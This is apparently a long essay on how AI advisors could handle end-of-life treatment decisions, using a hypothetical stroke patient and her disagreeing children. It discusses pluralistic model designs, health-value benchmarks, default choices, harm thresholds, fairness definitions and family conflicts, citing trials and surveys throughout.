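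A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever outlook the user specifies. If Mrs Lin's daughter wrote that her mother dreaded depending on other people, the model would probably advise stopping treatment unless the doctors expected a good recovery. If Mrs Lin's son wrote that his mother thought life was worth prolonging in any condition, it would advise continuing.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of that population would refuse the ventilator in Mrs Lin's condition and 40% would accept it, the model would advise stopping it in about 60% of conversations and continuing it in the rest.

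If the model chose its advice at random, Mrs Lin's son and daughter could ask the same question on the same evening and get opposite advice, for no reason to do with her. Either of them could also keep asking until the model agreed. Random advice would also match patients' wishes less often than always giving the most common answer. If 60% of patients want to stop treatment and 40% want to continue, and the model gives each answer at random in those proportions, its advice matches the patient's wishes in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. Always advising "stop" would match in 60%.

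Sorensen and colleagues had other uses in mind for distributional pluralism, such as simulating a population or piloting a survey, and they accept that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. A hospital could reasonably use such a model to estimate how many hospice beds it will need. The Lins might also like to know that 60% of people would refuse, but a model can report that figure without choosing its answers at random. Someone would still have to decide which population the figure should describe, and it would probably differ between people in Wuhan, 78-year-old American women and intensive care doctors.

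It is hard to decide which options are reasonable enough to include in an Overton answer. In the American and Japanese surveys, doctors were much less likely than patients to favour treatment to the very end. A panel of doctors might therefore leave indefinite ventilation off the list, and families who wanted it would never see it. The opposite mistake is false balance, where a model presents a fringe view as if it had as much support as the others. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. The Lins would learn more if the model stated how much evidence there is that their mother would choose each answer. A balanced list of options would not help them much if it ignored her remark about machines.

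### Who supplies the outlook

Steering looks like the best of the three for a single patient because only it can give advice based on what she valued. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both personalisation and cultural alignment as steerable pluralism. The two are technically similar, since in both the developer or user adds information and the model adjusts. But with personalisation the patient supplies her own outlook, while with cultural alignment someone else assigns it to her.

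An outlook assigned to a model is likely to be a stereotype, partly because of the text models learn from. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) points out that this text is often about a group and not from it, so a model told to answer as a Black woman may reproduce what outsiders think Black women are like. Peters and colleagues also held eight workshops with people in Peru and Argentina and with Latin American migrants in Britain, and concluded that nobody can neatly separate culture from money, geography and local logistics. If a model learns that rural Peruvians prefer to die at home, for example, that preference may mostly reflect the distance to the nearest hospital.

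Better data can make a model more accurate about a country's values but no more accurate about an individual patient's. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 training examples, then trained separate versions of a small model for five of the countries. This reduced the gap between the model's values and the country's by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. To measure national tendencies, they asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of the models' answers was more typical of values commonly held in the country, not which one they agreed with. A model could do very well on this question and still be wrong about patients whose values are not typical of their country.

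A simple classifier in their study used a person's answers to the whole survey to identify which of the five countries the person came from, and it was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This doesn't show that nationality matters more than the other results suggest, because the classifier had dozens of answers from which to infer one country. A doctor who knows only Mrs Lin's country has to predict a particular answer from that one fact, which is far harder.

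The model usually learns about a patient's outlook from a relative, even when the description is accurate. Mrs Lin's son can steer the model towards continuing treatment by typing one sentence about her, whether or not she would have agreed with it. The model should therefore ask where the description came from, and give more weight to "she told me in March that she didn't want machines" than to "she was very traditional".

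### Testing pluralism on health questions

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark for pluralism in health. Its questions come from existing surveys and sets of moral dilemmas. A language model filtered out those that did not concern health or did not divide opinion, leaving 13,601 short situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. People checked a tenth of the items and judged 80% of those to be about health; the doubtful ones included "Spanking my children".

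The score for Overton pluralism is the share of the relevant values listed for a situation that an answer covers, as judged by a second model. The values listed for "Abstain from vaccination", for example, include health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. For steerable pluralism, the score is the share of answers that fit the requested outlook. For distributional pluralism, it is the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the population's.

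Shetty and colleagues tested eight models, all now long out of date. They compared each model on its own with the same model instructed to reflect different values, and with more elaborate methods such as ModPlural, in which the main model uses the output of six smaller models trained on text from different communities. ModPlural covered values less well than a simple instruction did on the usual, aligned versions of all eight models.

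Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), a group that included two of the same researchers, then tried a more flexible method in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*. Their system, EthosAgents, invents six characters for each situation. Each has a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role, such as a "public health steward" who cares about collective wellbeing. A language model writes a comment from each character's point of view, and the main model combines the comments, selects one, or averages them, depending on the kind of pluralism.

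Zhong and colleagues report that EthosAgents did better than the plain model and ModPlural on most models. They did not compare it with the simple instruction that had performed best in the earlier comparison. But the two papers used the same benchmark and got identical results for the plain models, so we can compare the two methods ourselves.

| Share of relevant values covered | Plain model | Simple instruction | ModPlural | EthosAgents |
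|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8% | 22.9% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4% | 33.0% | 14.8% | 22.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 25.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 34.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3% | 29.4% | 25.1% | 42.7% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 21.1% |

The simple instruction beat EthosAgents on four of the seven models. One of EthosAgents' three wins is doubtful, because another table in the same paper gives 25.5% for Qwen2.5-14B in what looks like the same set-up. On Qwen2.5-7B, where EthosAgents did best, a single invented character raised coverage from 32% to 38%, nearly half of the total gain. One character can't provide diverse views, so part of the improvement must have another cause, perhaps that the model had more text to draw on.

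EthosAgents was more convincing at steering, with accuracy of about 58% to 67% on the models where it did best. Random guessing would score roughly 45%, since these items had 2.3 options on average. EthosAgents also came closest to the populations' spread of answers on every model.

The coverage measure has problems too. Shetty and colleagues found that it rewards length, because an answer with more sentences has more chances to mention a value. It also counts values rather than options, so a model could mention autonomy, health and family and still recommend the same treatment to everyone. One sample situation is donating a kidney when you have only one. The answer with better coverage called this selfless, described the risks and urged respect for cultural and religious beliefs. Most doctors would tell the person not to do it. An answer can therefore score high on coverage and still have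 the false balance that Sorensen and colleagues feared.

For the Lins, inventing six characters also seems a strange way to find out what people think, because two real people with opposing views are already at the bedside, and at least one of them has heard Mrs Lin talk about machines. Newer methods drop the extra voices. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains one small model to give several perspectives by itself. But those are also perspectives on a situation in general, and Mrs Lin's remark still has to come from her family.

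### Should the answer change with the language?

Researchers who build medical AI disagree about whether a model should give the same answer in every language. Most multilingual tests use translated questions from one country and count any different answer as an error. Critics think the right answer may depend on the place. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* describes a test that marked down advice to Indian women about breastfeeding because it left out US federal law.

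The same paper reports a 2026 survey of 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States: 170 in medicine, 121 in language technology and 57 in anthropology. Respondents had to choose whether an answer should rest only on current science, and so be the same in every language, or follow the medical practices of the culture to which the question's language belongs.

At least 75% of anthropologists in every country preferred adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany wanted the same answer in every language, compared with 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Only the German figure was further from an even split than chance could easily explain. Language technology specialists leaned towards consistency, with 61% choosing it on average. The medical group probably included students, since some gave graduation years as late as 2030. The target group included people from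 Asia, Africa or Latin America only if they worked in one of the three countries or held its citizenship.

Language models could not stand in for these people. When the researchers told 11 models to answer as medical professionals, about 84% of the answers favoured consistency, compared with 54% of the real professionals' answers. The models also did not reproduce the difference between American and German doctors. A developer who asked a model what doctors want would have overestimated how much they agree.

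The survey forced a choice that designers of an advisor don't have to make. Of the 44 people who added relevant comments, 13 said the medical content should stay the same while the communication adapts, which was the most common view. That is a good start, but end-of-life advice has more than two parts. A stroke patient's chance of waking doesn't depend on the language of the question. The law depends on where she is, how to break bad news depends on who is listening, and whether to continue treatment depends on what she valued. The language is not a reliable guide to any of these. If Mrs Lin's son types in Mandarin from a hospital in Ohio, a model that responded with Chinese law and medical customs would be wrong about how the hospital operates and quite possibly about what his mother valued.

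The physician and AI researcher Isaac Kohane thinks models can and should reflect ethical differences between ZIP codes, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). In *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025), he calls for an international effort to collect both the decisions people make in clinical situations and the decisions they think they should make. Keeping the two separate will be essential because a model tuned only to what happens locally could learn the effects of poverty as if they were values.

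### Treatment continues while nobody decides

Even a model that avoids all these mistakes can't avoid some default, because at every moment treatment either continues or doesn't. If the model lists the reasonable options, checks whose outlook it is using, and declines to recommend anything about Mrs Lin because it has too little information, her ventilator stays on. If the family had consulted it before the doctors connected her, declining would have left the decision to the hospital's usual practice.

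Hospitals already have a default. Smith, writing on the palliative care site GeriPal, notes that when a patient has signed no form, the default is arguably full resuscitation. Patients' values may do little to change that. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation* followed American dialysis patients who had said what kind of care they would value if they became seriously ill. The most common answer was care focused on comfort, but most of those who died during the study received fairly intensive treatment, regardless of their answer.

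Defaults also influence what patients say they want. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly gave each of 132 outpatients with incurable lung diseases one of three real advance directives. One form had comfort already ticked as the goal of care, another had extending life ticked, and the third had neither ticked. Patients could cross out a ticked answer and choose another.

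| Chose comfort as their goal | Comfort already ticked | Nothing ticked | Life extension already ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 trial | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| 2020 trial | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |

In the first trial, 43% of patients crossed out the alternative and chose comfort when the form had preselected the alternative. When the form had preselected comfort, 23% still did not choose it. For about a third of patients, the choice therefore seems to have depended on the form. The researchers later phoned the patients, explained the experiment and offered to change their answers. Two of the 95 who had returned a form asked to reconsider, and neither changed a decision about treatment.

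*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports a larger trial of 515 patients. The default had a slightly smaller effect on their choices, a difference of 26 percentage points, and only about half of the patients returned a valid form. The trial found no differences between the groups in where patients died, how often they entered intensive care or what their hospital care cost. Perhaps the forms mattered only for patients who lost capacity, or, as with the dialysis patients, hospitals provided much the same care as they would have without the forms.

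Chinese patients seem to be about as easy to influence with defaults, although their initial preferences differ. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, 66% of cancer patients chose life extension when it was preselected on the form, and 33% did when comfort was preselected. On two versions of the form without a default, 58% and 37% chose life extension, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

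Halpern and colleagues suggest that many patients may not hold deep preferences about these choices and instead form them when asked. This is plausible for the third who accepted the form's preselected answer, but not for the patients who took the trouble to cross it out. If Mrs Lin would have signed either form, she may have had no preference for a model to predict. A model trained on signed directives could also partly learn which answer the hospital had preselected.

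Patients in these trials could cross out the default, but someone on a ventilator can't, and a family using a chatbot usually can't see it.

### Four possible defaults

The obvious default is to preserve life until somebody shows a reason to stop. The best argument for it is that the family can stop treatment next week but can't undo a death. This argument is weaker where law or custom prevents doctors from withdrawing a ventilator, as in Israel and parts of Asia, because continuing "for now" may commit Mrs Lin to the ventilator permanently. Even where withdrawal is routine, families can put off a painful decision for months if nobody sets a date for it.

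A developer could instead tell the model to follow local law, which is public and which people can vote to change. The law limits what an advisor may recommend, and a doctor who followed advice that ignored it could end up in court. But laws on end-of-life care are a poor substitute for a recommendation, because they mostly settle who decides and what evidence they need, and rarely what a good decision would be. The laws of South Korea and Taiwan could lead to opposite outcomes for Mrs Lin, and neither outcome depends on which of her children understood her better.

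Putting individual choice first would suit a patient who had clearly made a choice, but Mrs Lin made two remarks that point in different directions. If this default means discounting the family's judgment, it will fail patients who wanted their relatives to have the last word. The model could count "my son will decide" as an individual choice too, but it would first have to find out whether she was one of those patients.

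The last of the four defaults is to ask before advising. The model would ask what Mrs Lin said, when and to whom, whom she wanted to decide, where she is in hospital and what her doctors expect. Only this default would bring out the remark about machines. But there is no time to answer six questions when a patient's heart has stopped. The model can also only ask the person using it, who may be the son, and he never heard the remark.

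There is also some evidence that making people think harder doesn't change their choices. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, researchers encouraged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate and made others answer by instinct. The two groups chose much the same treatments in four scenarios. This weakens the case for long reflection exercises more than the case for asking patients what they value, because those patients already knew their own minds as well as anyone could, while a chatbot has no information about Mrs Lin until someone provides it.

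The best policy is probably to ask first, stay within local law, continue treatment in the meantime, and set a date for deciding. This policy is not neutral, because it treats wrongly stopping treatment as worse than wrongly continuing it. A patient who would have refused the ventilator has to endure it for a few more days while others make sure of the patient's wishes.

### How sure is sure enough?

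We can write that judgment as a number. Let p be the probability that Mrs Lin would refuse the ventilator. Suppose the harm is 1 if the doctors continue ventilation when she would have refused it, and 4 if they stop when she would have wanted it continued.

expected harm of continuing = p × 1

expected harm of stopping = (1 − p) × 4

Stopping does less expected harm only if p, the chance that she would refuse, is greater than 4 × (1 − p), so the doctors should stop only if p is above 0.8. In general, if wrongly stopping is k times as bad as wrongly continuing, they should stop when p is above k / (k + 1).

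| How many times worse it is to stop wrongly | Stop only if the chance of refusal exceeds |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

The choice of ratio can change the model's advice. In the invented example from the section on prediction, 68% of women with Mrs Lin's background who had spoken against machines would refuse ventilation. A model would advise her family to continue ventilation if the ratio were 4 and to stop if it were 2, even though both versions would have the same evidence about her and agree about what she probably wanted.

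A ratio of 4 also has consequences that many people would find hard to accept. Suppose doctors know that 70 of 100 patients would refuse treatment, but know nothing else about them. Continuing treatment for everyone does 70 units of harm, and stopping it for everyone does 30 × 4 = 120. Under the rule, the doctors would therefore treat all 100, including the 70 who would refuse.

Ahmad argues that developers should penalise wrongly recommending a do-not-resuscitate order more heavily in training than wrongly failing to recommend one. He considers the first error graver because it can't be undone, while doctors and relatives can still review the lack of an order. This seems right for most patients who might recover, but he doesn't say how much heavier the penalty should be, and it is hard to see how anyone could set one figure for everybody.

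The ratio depends on the patient's prognosis and beliefs. Wrongly stopping treatment might deprive one patient of ten good years and another of a few more days of unconsciousness. A woman who considers life sacred might set the ratio at 100, while someone who dreads lying helpless more than dying might set it below 1. A doctor who worries about being sued and an insurer who pays for each day in intensive care would have their own ratios, but neither has much claim to impose them on Mrs Lin.

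Substituted judgment suggests using the patient's own ratio. Doctors could ask her for it while she still has capacity, for example with "How sure would we have to be that you'd want to stop?" Hardly anyone has recorded an answer, so the model would have to estimate it from the same limited evidence it uses to estimate her wishes. If it can't, it should show the family the threshold and how the advice would change with a different one. The Lins might disagree about whether two or four is closer to how their mother saw things, but that would be useful because they would at least be disagreeing about her views.

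### Fairness between groups

A hospital using such a model will also want to know whether it treats groups of patients fairly. Ahmad applies the standard definitions of algorithmic fairness to do-not-resuscitate orders and finds that none is enough.

Demographic parity requires the model to recommend orders at the same rate in every group. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients in group A would want an order, but only 20 of 100 in group B. A perfect model would recommend 40 and 20, which violates demographic parity. If the hospital forced both rates to 30, then at best 10 people in group A would go without an order they wanted, and 10 people in group B would get one they would have refused. If an unwanted order counts as four times as harmful as a missed one, that is 10 + 40 = 50 units of harm, compared with none from the perfect model. Ahmad calls this moral homogenisation, because the equal rates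 erase a real difference in what people want.

But the difference may not be real, since doctors may have raised the subject less often with one group. If 40 people in group B would also want an order but the hospital asked only half of them, a model trained on its records would recommend 20 orders where it should recommend 40. The recorded rates would be the same whether the groups wanted different things or doctors had asked one group less often, so unequal rates should prompt an investigation rather than an automatic correction.

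Equalised odds instead compares error rates across groups. In every group, the model should identify the same share of the patients who would want an order, and wrongly recommend one for the same share of those who would not. This allows the groups to differ in how many patients want an order. The model that found four times as many refusals at the hospital that recorded patients' remarks would also fail this test. But a developer could pass it by making the model ignore remarks at both hospitals, which would not help patients at either.

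It also conflicts with another goal, that a model's probabilities should mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose a model gives each patient either a 90% or a 20% chance of wanting an order, these figures are accurate in both groups, and the model recommends an order for patients at 90%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given 90% | 50 | 20 |
| Patients given 20% | 50 | 80 |
| Would want an order | 55 | 34 |
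| Share of those whom the model identifies | 82% | 53% |
| Share of the others for whom it wrongly recommends an order | 11% | 3% |

The errors differ because the model has less information about the members of group B who want an order, not because anyone has treated group B worse. To equalise the errors, the hospital would have to act on a 90% chance differently depending on the patient's group or collect better information about group B, and only the better information would improve anyone's care.

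Other definitions apply to individuals. One requires a model to treat similar patients alike, but two women with the same stroke, age and scan can want opposite things, so the result depends on whether "similar" includes what they valued. Another requires the recommendation to stay the same if only the patient's race changed. Ahmad objects that we can't change a person's race and hold the rest of her life constant. He would rather let race affect the prediction through the patient's values but not through gaps in her records. That distinction is right in principle, but it is hard to apply when a Black patient refuses an order because she distrusts the hospital. Her wish is real but has an unjust cause, and no statistical method can determine whether it should affect the prediction.

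Ahmad's procedural requirements are easier to meet. Families and doctors should be able to see which evidence the model used, challenge it and get a human review. The model should also date this evidence so that it doesn't treat a wish from ten years ago as current, an error he calls the "frozen self". He is less careful about religion, suggesting that AI surrogates in Muslim settings should encode Islamic values such as consultation and acceptance of divine decree. Muslims disagree about withdrawing treatment, and so do their doctors. A model that applied one interpretation of these values to all Muslims would do what he warns against with race.

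### Labels for a model's values

If a model must have a default and a threshold, its developers could at least disclose them. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announces a paper in NEJM AI, led by Kohane, that proposes labels for this purpose. The idea extends the "Model Facts" label, which Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed in *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users* to show clinicians when they should and shouldn't rely on a prediction.

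According to *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a "Values In the Model" label would report how a system behaves on a library of cases in which values affect the decision. It might show that the system usually agrees with most insurers but not with most patients. A hospital comparing two products would want this information, which is currently hard to get.

The label depends on tests that have so far been unreliable. In VALUEPRISM, a model's apparent top principle often depended on who had scored the cases, so a developer could not yet confidently print "this model values autonomy most." The model would also need to be retested with every update.

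Reporting how a model behaves would be safer than reporting its principles. Testers could give a model ten versions of Mrs Lin's case that differ only in how likely she is to refuse the ventilator, and note the probability at which the advice changes from continuing to stopping. If it changes at 70%, the model is acting as if wrongly stopping were about 2.3 times as bad as wrongly continuing. Testers could also reverse the patient's stated wish and report how often the advice reverses too. A doctor can understand both figures without a theory of ethics, and can disagree with them.

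Labels would do less for families. Mrs Lin's daughter, using a chatbot, won't look up a document written for hospital buyers. The answer itself would need to explain that the advice to continue assumes stopping wrongly is four times as bad as continuing wrongly, and that the advice would change if her mother had thought it only twice as bad.

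## When the patient's wishes and the family's conflict

Even if a chatbot explained its assumptions to Mrs Lin's daughter, her brother could still reject them. Families and patients can conflict in at least four ways, and a method that helps with one kind of conflict can do harm in another. For example, a vote might help relatives who remember a patient differently, but they shouldn't vote on a refusal she signed.

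### Four different conflicts

Sometimes the patient's wish is clear and the family opposes it. Suppose a man who has spent two years on dialysis signs a directive refusing it if he loses capacity. After his stroke, his wife accepts that he meant it but thinks he was wrong, and asks the doctors to continue. She can reasonably ask whether he had this kind of stroke in mind, whether he had capacity when he signed, and whether he wanted her to have any leeway, as many of Sehgal's dialysis patients did. If the answers support the directive, the doctors should follow it. They owe her an explanation and time to say goodbye, but her disagreement is not a reason to continue dialysis.

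In other families, the patient chose someone to decide for her, and that person now seems to be ignoring her wishes. Suppose a woman has often told her brother that she dreads nursing homes. She appoints him to decide for her, and he agrees to surgery that will probably leave her in one. He may be betraying her, or he may be doing what she chose him for, since people appoint a relative partly to handle what they can't foresee. The doctors should ask him how his choice fits what she told him. He might answer that she hated the filthy home where her friend died and that this one is different, which is the kind of judgment she trusted him to make. But if he can't connect his choice to anything about her, or if she told him to follow her wishes strictly, he has exceeded the authority she gave him and the doctors should challenge his decision.

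Relatives can also disagree about what the patient wanted. For example, one sister remembers their father admiring a neighbour who refused chemotherapy, while the other remembers him saying he would fight for every month. Both want to do what he would have chosen, so their dispute is about evidence, and they need to compare what each heard and when.

Finally, relatives may agree about what the patient wanted and still want something different themselves. For example, three children may all say their mother would refuse the ventilator, then ask the doctors to leave it on. Some surrogates press for more treatment because they are afraid of having caused the death, according to Relias Media's *Study*. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their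 own aside.

These children already know their mother's wishes, so better evidence of them won't help. A doctor can ease some of their burden by asking "What would she tell us to do?" instead of "What do you want us to do?", and then making the recommendation to stop treatment herself. She might also wait a few days so that a grandson can fly in. Many patients would gladly agree to that delay for their family's sake, but few who had refused a ventilator would agree to months on one.

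The Lins look most like the two sisters, but nobody has confirmed this by asking Mrs Lin's son what his mother would say if she woke for five minutes. If he answers "keep going", he and his sister disagree about the evidence. If he answers "she'd say stop, but she left it to me and I think she'd be wrong", they disagree about how much authority she gave him. If he answers "she'd say stop, but I can't do it", they agree about what their mother would want, and he needs a different kind of help.

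### Voting among relatives

Relatives who disagree about the evidence could vote. If each of three relatives is right 68% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right in 31.4% of cases (0.68³) and exactly two are right in 44.4% (3 × 0.68² × 0.32). The majority is therefore right about 76% of the time, more often than any one of them.

In real families, the mistakes are related. Three children who all hope their mother will recover will all tend to overestimate how much she wants treatment. If this shared hope determined all three votes in half of cases, and the children judged independently in the rest, the majority would be right only 72% of the time.

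Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, studied how well relatives predict a patient's wishes in 64 Swiss families. In each family, one randomly chosen member played the patient and answered 24 questions, such as whether she would want antibiotics for pneumonia if she were in a persistent vegetative state. Her relatives first predicted her answers separately, then made a joint prediction after discussion. The researchers also used the separate predictions to calculate what the result of a vote would have been.

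The same three researchers, Frey, Herzog and Hertwig, later asked how people would want such a decision made. *Deciding on behalf of others* (2018) reports telephone interviews from 2012 with 2,010 people in Germany and Switzerland. Half imagined being the incapacitated patient and half imagined being a close relative. Both groups rated six ways of deciding from 1 to 10.

| Who or what decides | Correct predictions (2014) | Median rating by "patients" (2018) | Median rating by "relatives" (2018) |
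|---|---|---|---|
| The person the patient chose | 68% | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| The family, by discussion | 71% | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| The family, by vote | 72% | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| The relative whom the law assigns | 70% | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| What most similar patients would choose | – | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| A doctor | – | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to matter, and a relative picked at random was right 67% of the time. But on the eight questions that divided the "patients" most evenly, only discussion and voting were more accurate than guessing. Frey and colleagues conclude that families can share the decision, as most people would like to, without losing accuracy. That seems right for families like these, who volunteered for a study and were imagining an illness. A family already in dispute may find discussion much harder.

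Voting has two weaknesses that an average doesn't show. It lowers accuracy for a patient whose family tends to misread her. If each of three relatives is right about her wishes only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Voting can also override what one person knows. If the Lins had a third child who lived abroad and never heard either remark, his vote would decide the outcome even though he knew the least.

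When two children disagree, their vote is tied and the tie-breaking rule decides. Ties made up 17% of the simulated votes in the Swiss experiment. By the researchers' calculation, voting was right 71% of the time when a tie counted as "no treatment" and 64% of the time when it counted as "treatment", so in most tied cases the "patient" had refused treatment. Relatives in the study generally leaned towards treatment, which may be why an even split among them more often meant that the patient had refused. The participants were mostly healthy and had an average age of about 40, so the result is a poor reason to stop Mrs Lin's ventilator, but it undermines the assumption that a divided family should count as a vote to continue.

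### A prediction that relatives may reject

Howard and colleagues suggest using a preference predictor as a "soft default" that doctors would follow unless the surrogate objects. A surrogate who doesn't know what the patient wanted could start from the prediction, and one who does know could tell the doctors.

Researchers interviewed 26 Americans who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Twenty-one would support using a tool that predicts patients' wishes if it made surrogates more accurate. One woman, who was deciding for her husband of more than 60 years, thought it might reassure people that they were "not alone in this mess". Nearly all the interviewees insisted that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the tool, and several worried that hospitals would otherwise use its predictions to deny patients expensive care.

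These surrogates' support doesn't contradict the very low ratings in the table, because the Germans and Swiss were rating a rule that would make the decision by itself. Frey and colleagues describe an earlier survey that asked people only whether they would want a prediction considered. About half did. Support was slightly higher when the question emphasised getting the treatment they wanted than when it emphasised sparing their family stress.

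One objection to the soft default is that it depends on relatives to catch the model's mistakes, and exhausted, grieving people will seldom reject what a doctor and a computer both propose. Suppose a model is right for 70 of 100 patients. For 20 of the 100, a relative knows something the model doesn't, and in those cases the relative is right 90% of the time and the model 50%. If all 20 relatives speak up, the final decisions are right for 78 patients. If half stay silent, the number falls to 74, and if none speak up it is 70, the same as letting the model decide.

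Silence is also more common in some families than others. In the real Telugu consultations that Shailya and colleagues studied, patients usually just agreed with the doctor. A hospital that treats "no objection" as consent would get consent most easily from families who consider it rude to contradict a doctor or who are following the conversation through an interpreter. The doctor should ask the relatives what they know about the patient before showing them any prediction, and write down their answer.

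Some evidence suggests that gentle prompts change less than one might fear. Courtright, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients*, tested prompts in the electronic records of 17 American intensive care units, covering 3,500 hospital stays by patients on ventilators. One prompt required clinicians to record whether they had offered comfort-focused care and, if not, why. With this prompt, 10.9% of patients were discharged to a hospice, compared with 7.3% under usual care, and orders for comfort care came about a day earlier. But neither deaths nor time in hospital changed measurably. However, this prompt reminded clinicians to make an offer. A model's statement of what the patient wanted might influence a family much more.

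A soft default could also weaken relatives' confidence that they know what the patient wanted. Howard and colleagues point out that this confidence protects surrogates from distress, so a prediction that contradicts them may make a hard decision harder to live with. That harm matters, but risking it seems justified when the relative is wrong and the patient would have hated the treatment.

A soft default would achieve very little for the Lins, because the son will object if the model recommends stopping treatment and the daughter will object if it recommends continuing. In a divided family, the default only determines which side has to object. The method suits a patient with one surrogate who is uncertain.

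### Treatment for a fixed time

Some disputes about a patient's wishes are partly disputes about her prognosis. If the Lins knew their mother would be talking in a month, or would never wake, they might agree. A time-limited trial gives them a chance to find out. The doctors and the surrogate agree to treat the patient fully for a set period, name the signs that would count as improvement, and meet when it ends to decide whether to continue. *Admission to intensive care*, a 2026 paper on very old patients, adds that the delay gives relatives time to understand the situation and trust the team.

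The idea of time-limited trials goes back to a US presidential commission in 1983, but researchers have hardly tested it. Rußwurm (2025), in *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine*, found only one prospective study of its effects. Three public hospitals in California trained their intensive care staff to conduct such trials and compared 113 patients from before the training with 96 from after it.

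| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Staff held a discussion with the family | 60% | 96% |
| Staff asked about the patient's values | 46% | 98% |
| Staff named signs that would show improvement | 21% | 88% |
| Days in intensive care | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Patients who had invasive procedures | 86% | 73% |
| Deaths | 58.4% | 58.3% |

The unchanged death rate is too weak a basis for the researchers' inference that time-limited trials identify the patients who don't benefit from more treatment. With so few patients, the true difference in deaths could have been about 13 percentage points in either direction, and other things may have changed at the hospitals between the two periods. The improvement in conversations is more convincing because it was so large. Before the training, in more than half of cases, staff had not asked about the patient's values. *Study protocol for a randomized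 controlled trial* (Hashimoto, Putman and colleagues, 2024) has since described a planned randomised test in emergency departments.

A time-limited trial is wrong for a patient who clearly refused even a short period on a ventilator, because the trial would put her on one. Rußwurm also considers it worthless when the prognosis is dismal, because the family would be waiting to learn what the doctors already know.

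A short trial could also fail a patient who recovers slowly. Experts usually suggest about a week, but *Recommendations for time-limited trial in neurocritical care* says that a patient with a brain injury may need weeks or months. A study that Rußwurm describes found that even for patients over 80 in general intensive care, about 30% of the uncertainty about the outcome remained after seven days. Doctors can also be far too pessimistic. In a British study of intensive care patients with obstructive lung disease, the fifth of patients with the worst predicted outlook were given a 10% chance of survival on average, but 40% of them survived.

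Trying a ventilator for a limited time doesn't work where the family or the law forbids stopping it. Israel's ban on switching off ventilators can apply even when a competent patient asks, according to *End-of-Life Care in Israel*. According to the *Position Paper* of Tzohar, a rabbinic organisation in Israel, the accepted opinion among authorities on Jewish law allows doctors not to connect a patient to a ventilator but forbids disconnecting one, although some authorities permit disconnection in certain cases. A doctor who tells a family that follows this ruling "let's try it for a week" is offering an option they can't use. The doctor and family need to discuss whether to use a ventilator before it is started.

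### Family meetings and mediation

A mediator is someone with no stake in the outcome who helps people reach an agreement. In a hospital, the mediator might be a member of the ethics committee, a chaplain or a specially trained nurse. Trials of structured support for families suggest that it improves communication, but they give little reason to expect other benefits.

In a trial described by The Hospitalist, researchers randomly assigned 1,420 patients and their surrogates in five intensive care units to usual care or to extra support from trained nurses, who met families daily and arranged regular meetings. According to Howard and colleagues' summary, surrogates rated communication more highly but were no less distressed. In another trial, palliative care specialists held meetings to inform and support the families of patients with long-lasting critical illness. The meetings did not reduce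 anxiety or depression, and may have increased symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

Both trials enrolled families of very sick patients in general, most of which presumably weren't in conflict, so neither trial shows that mediation fails. Both also focused on how relatives felt. A meeting could upset a son because it made him face what his mother had said, and still lead to a decision closer to the one she would have made. But a hospital shouldn't promise families that a meeting will make them feel better.

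In the Swiss experiment, relatives wrote down their predictions before anyone spoke, so the researchers had a record of what each person thought before the others influenced them. A mediator could likewise begin such a meeting by taking each relative's account privately. A daughter whose brothers normally speak for the family would then have given her evidence before anyone could talk over her.

### What an AI advisor should do

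An AI system could help to prepare that record without predicting anything. Its most useful output might be a page like this one.

| What the advisor has | Source | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "My son will decide" | Her doctor, who heard it | Whether he was to pass on her wishes or use his own judgment |
| She would not want machines | Her daughter, the only witness, after a friend's death | Whether she meant any ventilator or only a long time on one |
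| Treatment should continue | Her son, speaking now | Whether this is his prediction of her choice or his own wish |

Mrs Lin wrote none of these, so the advisor should not label them "Mrs Lin's preferences". It should keep anything she wrote or recorded herself separately, word for word and with its date, and show who reported everything else. If the advisor summarises "my sister says Mum hated machines" as "the patient prefers comfort care", the next doctor may never learn that only one person heard the remark.

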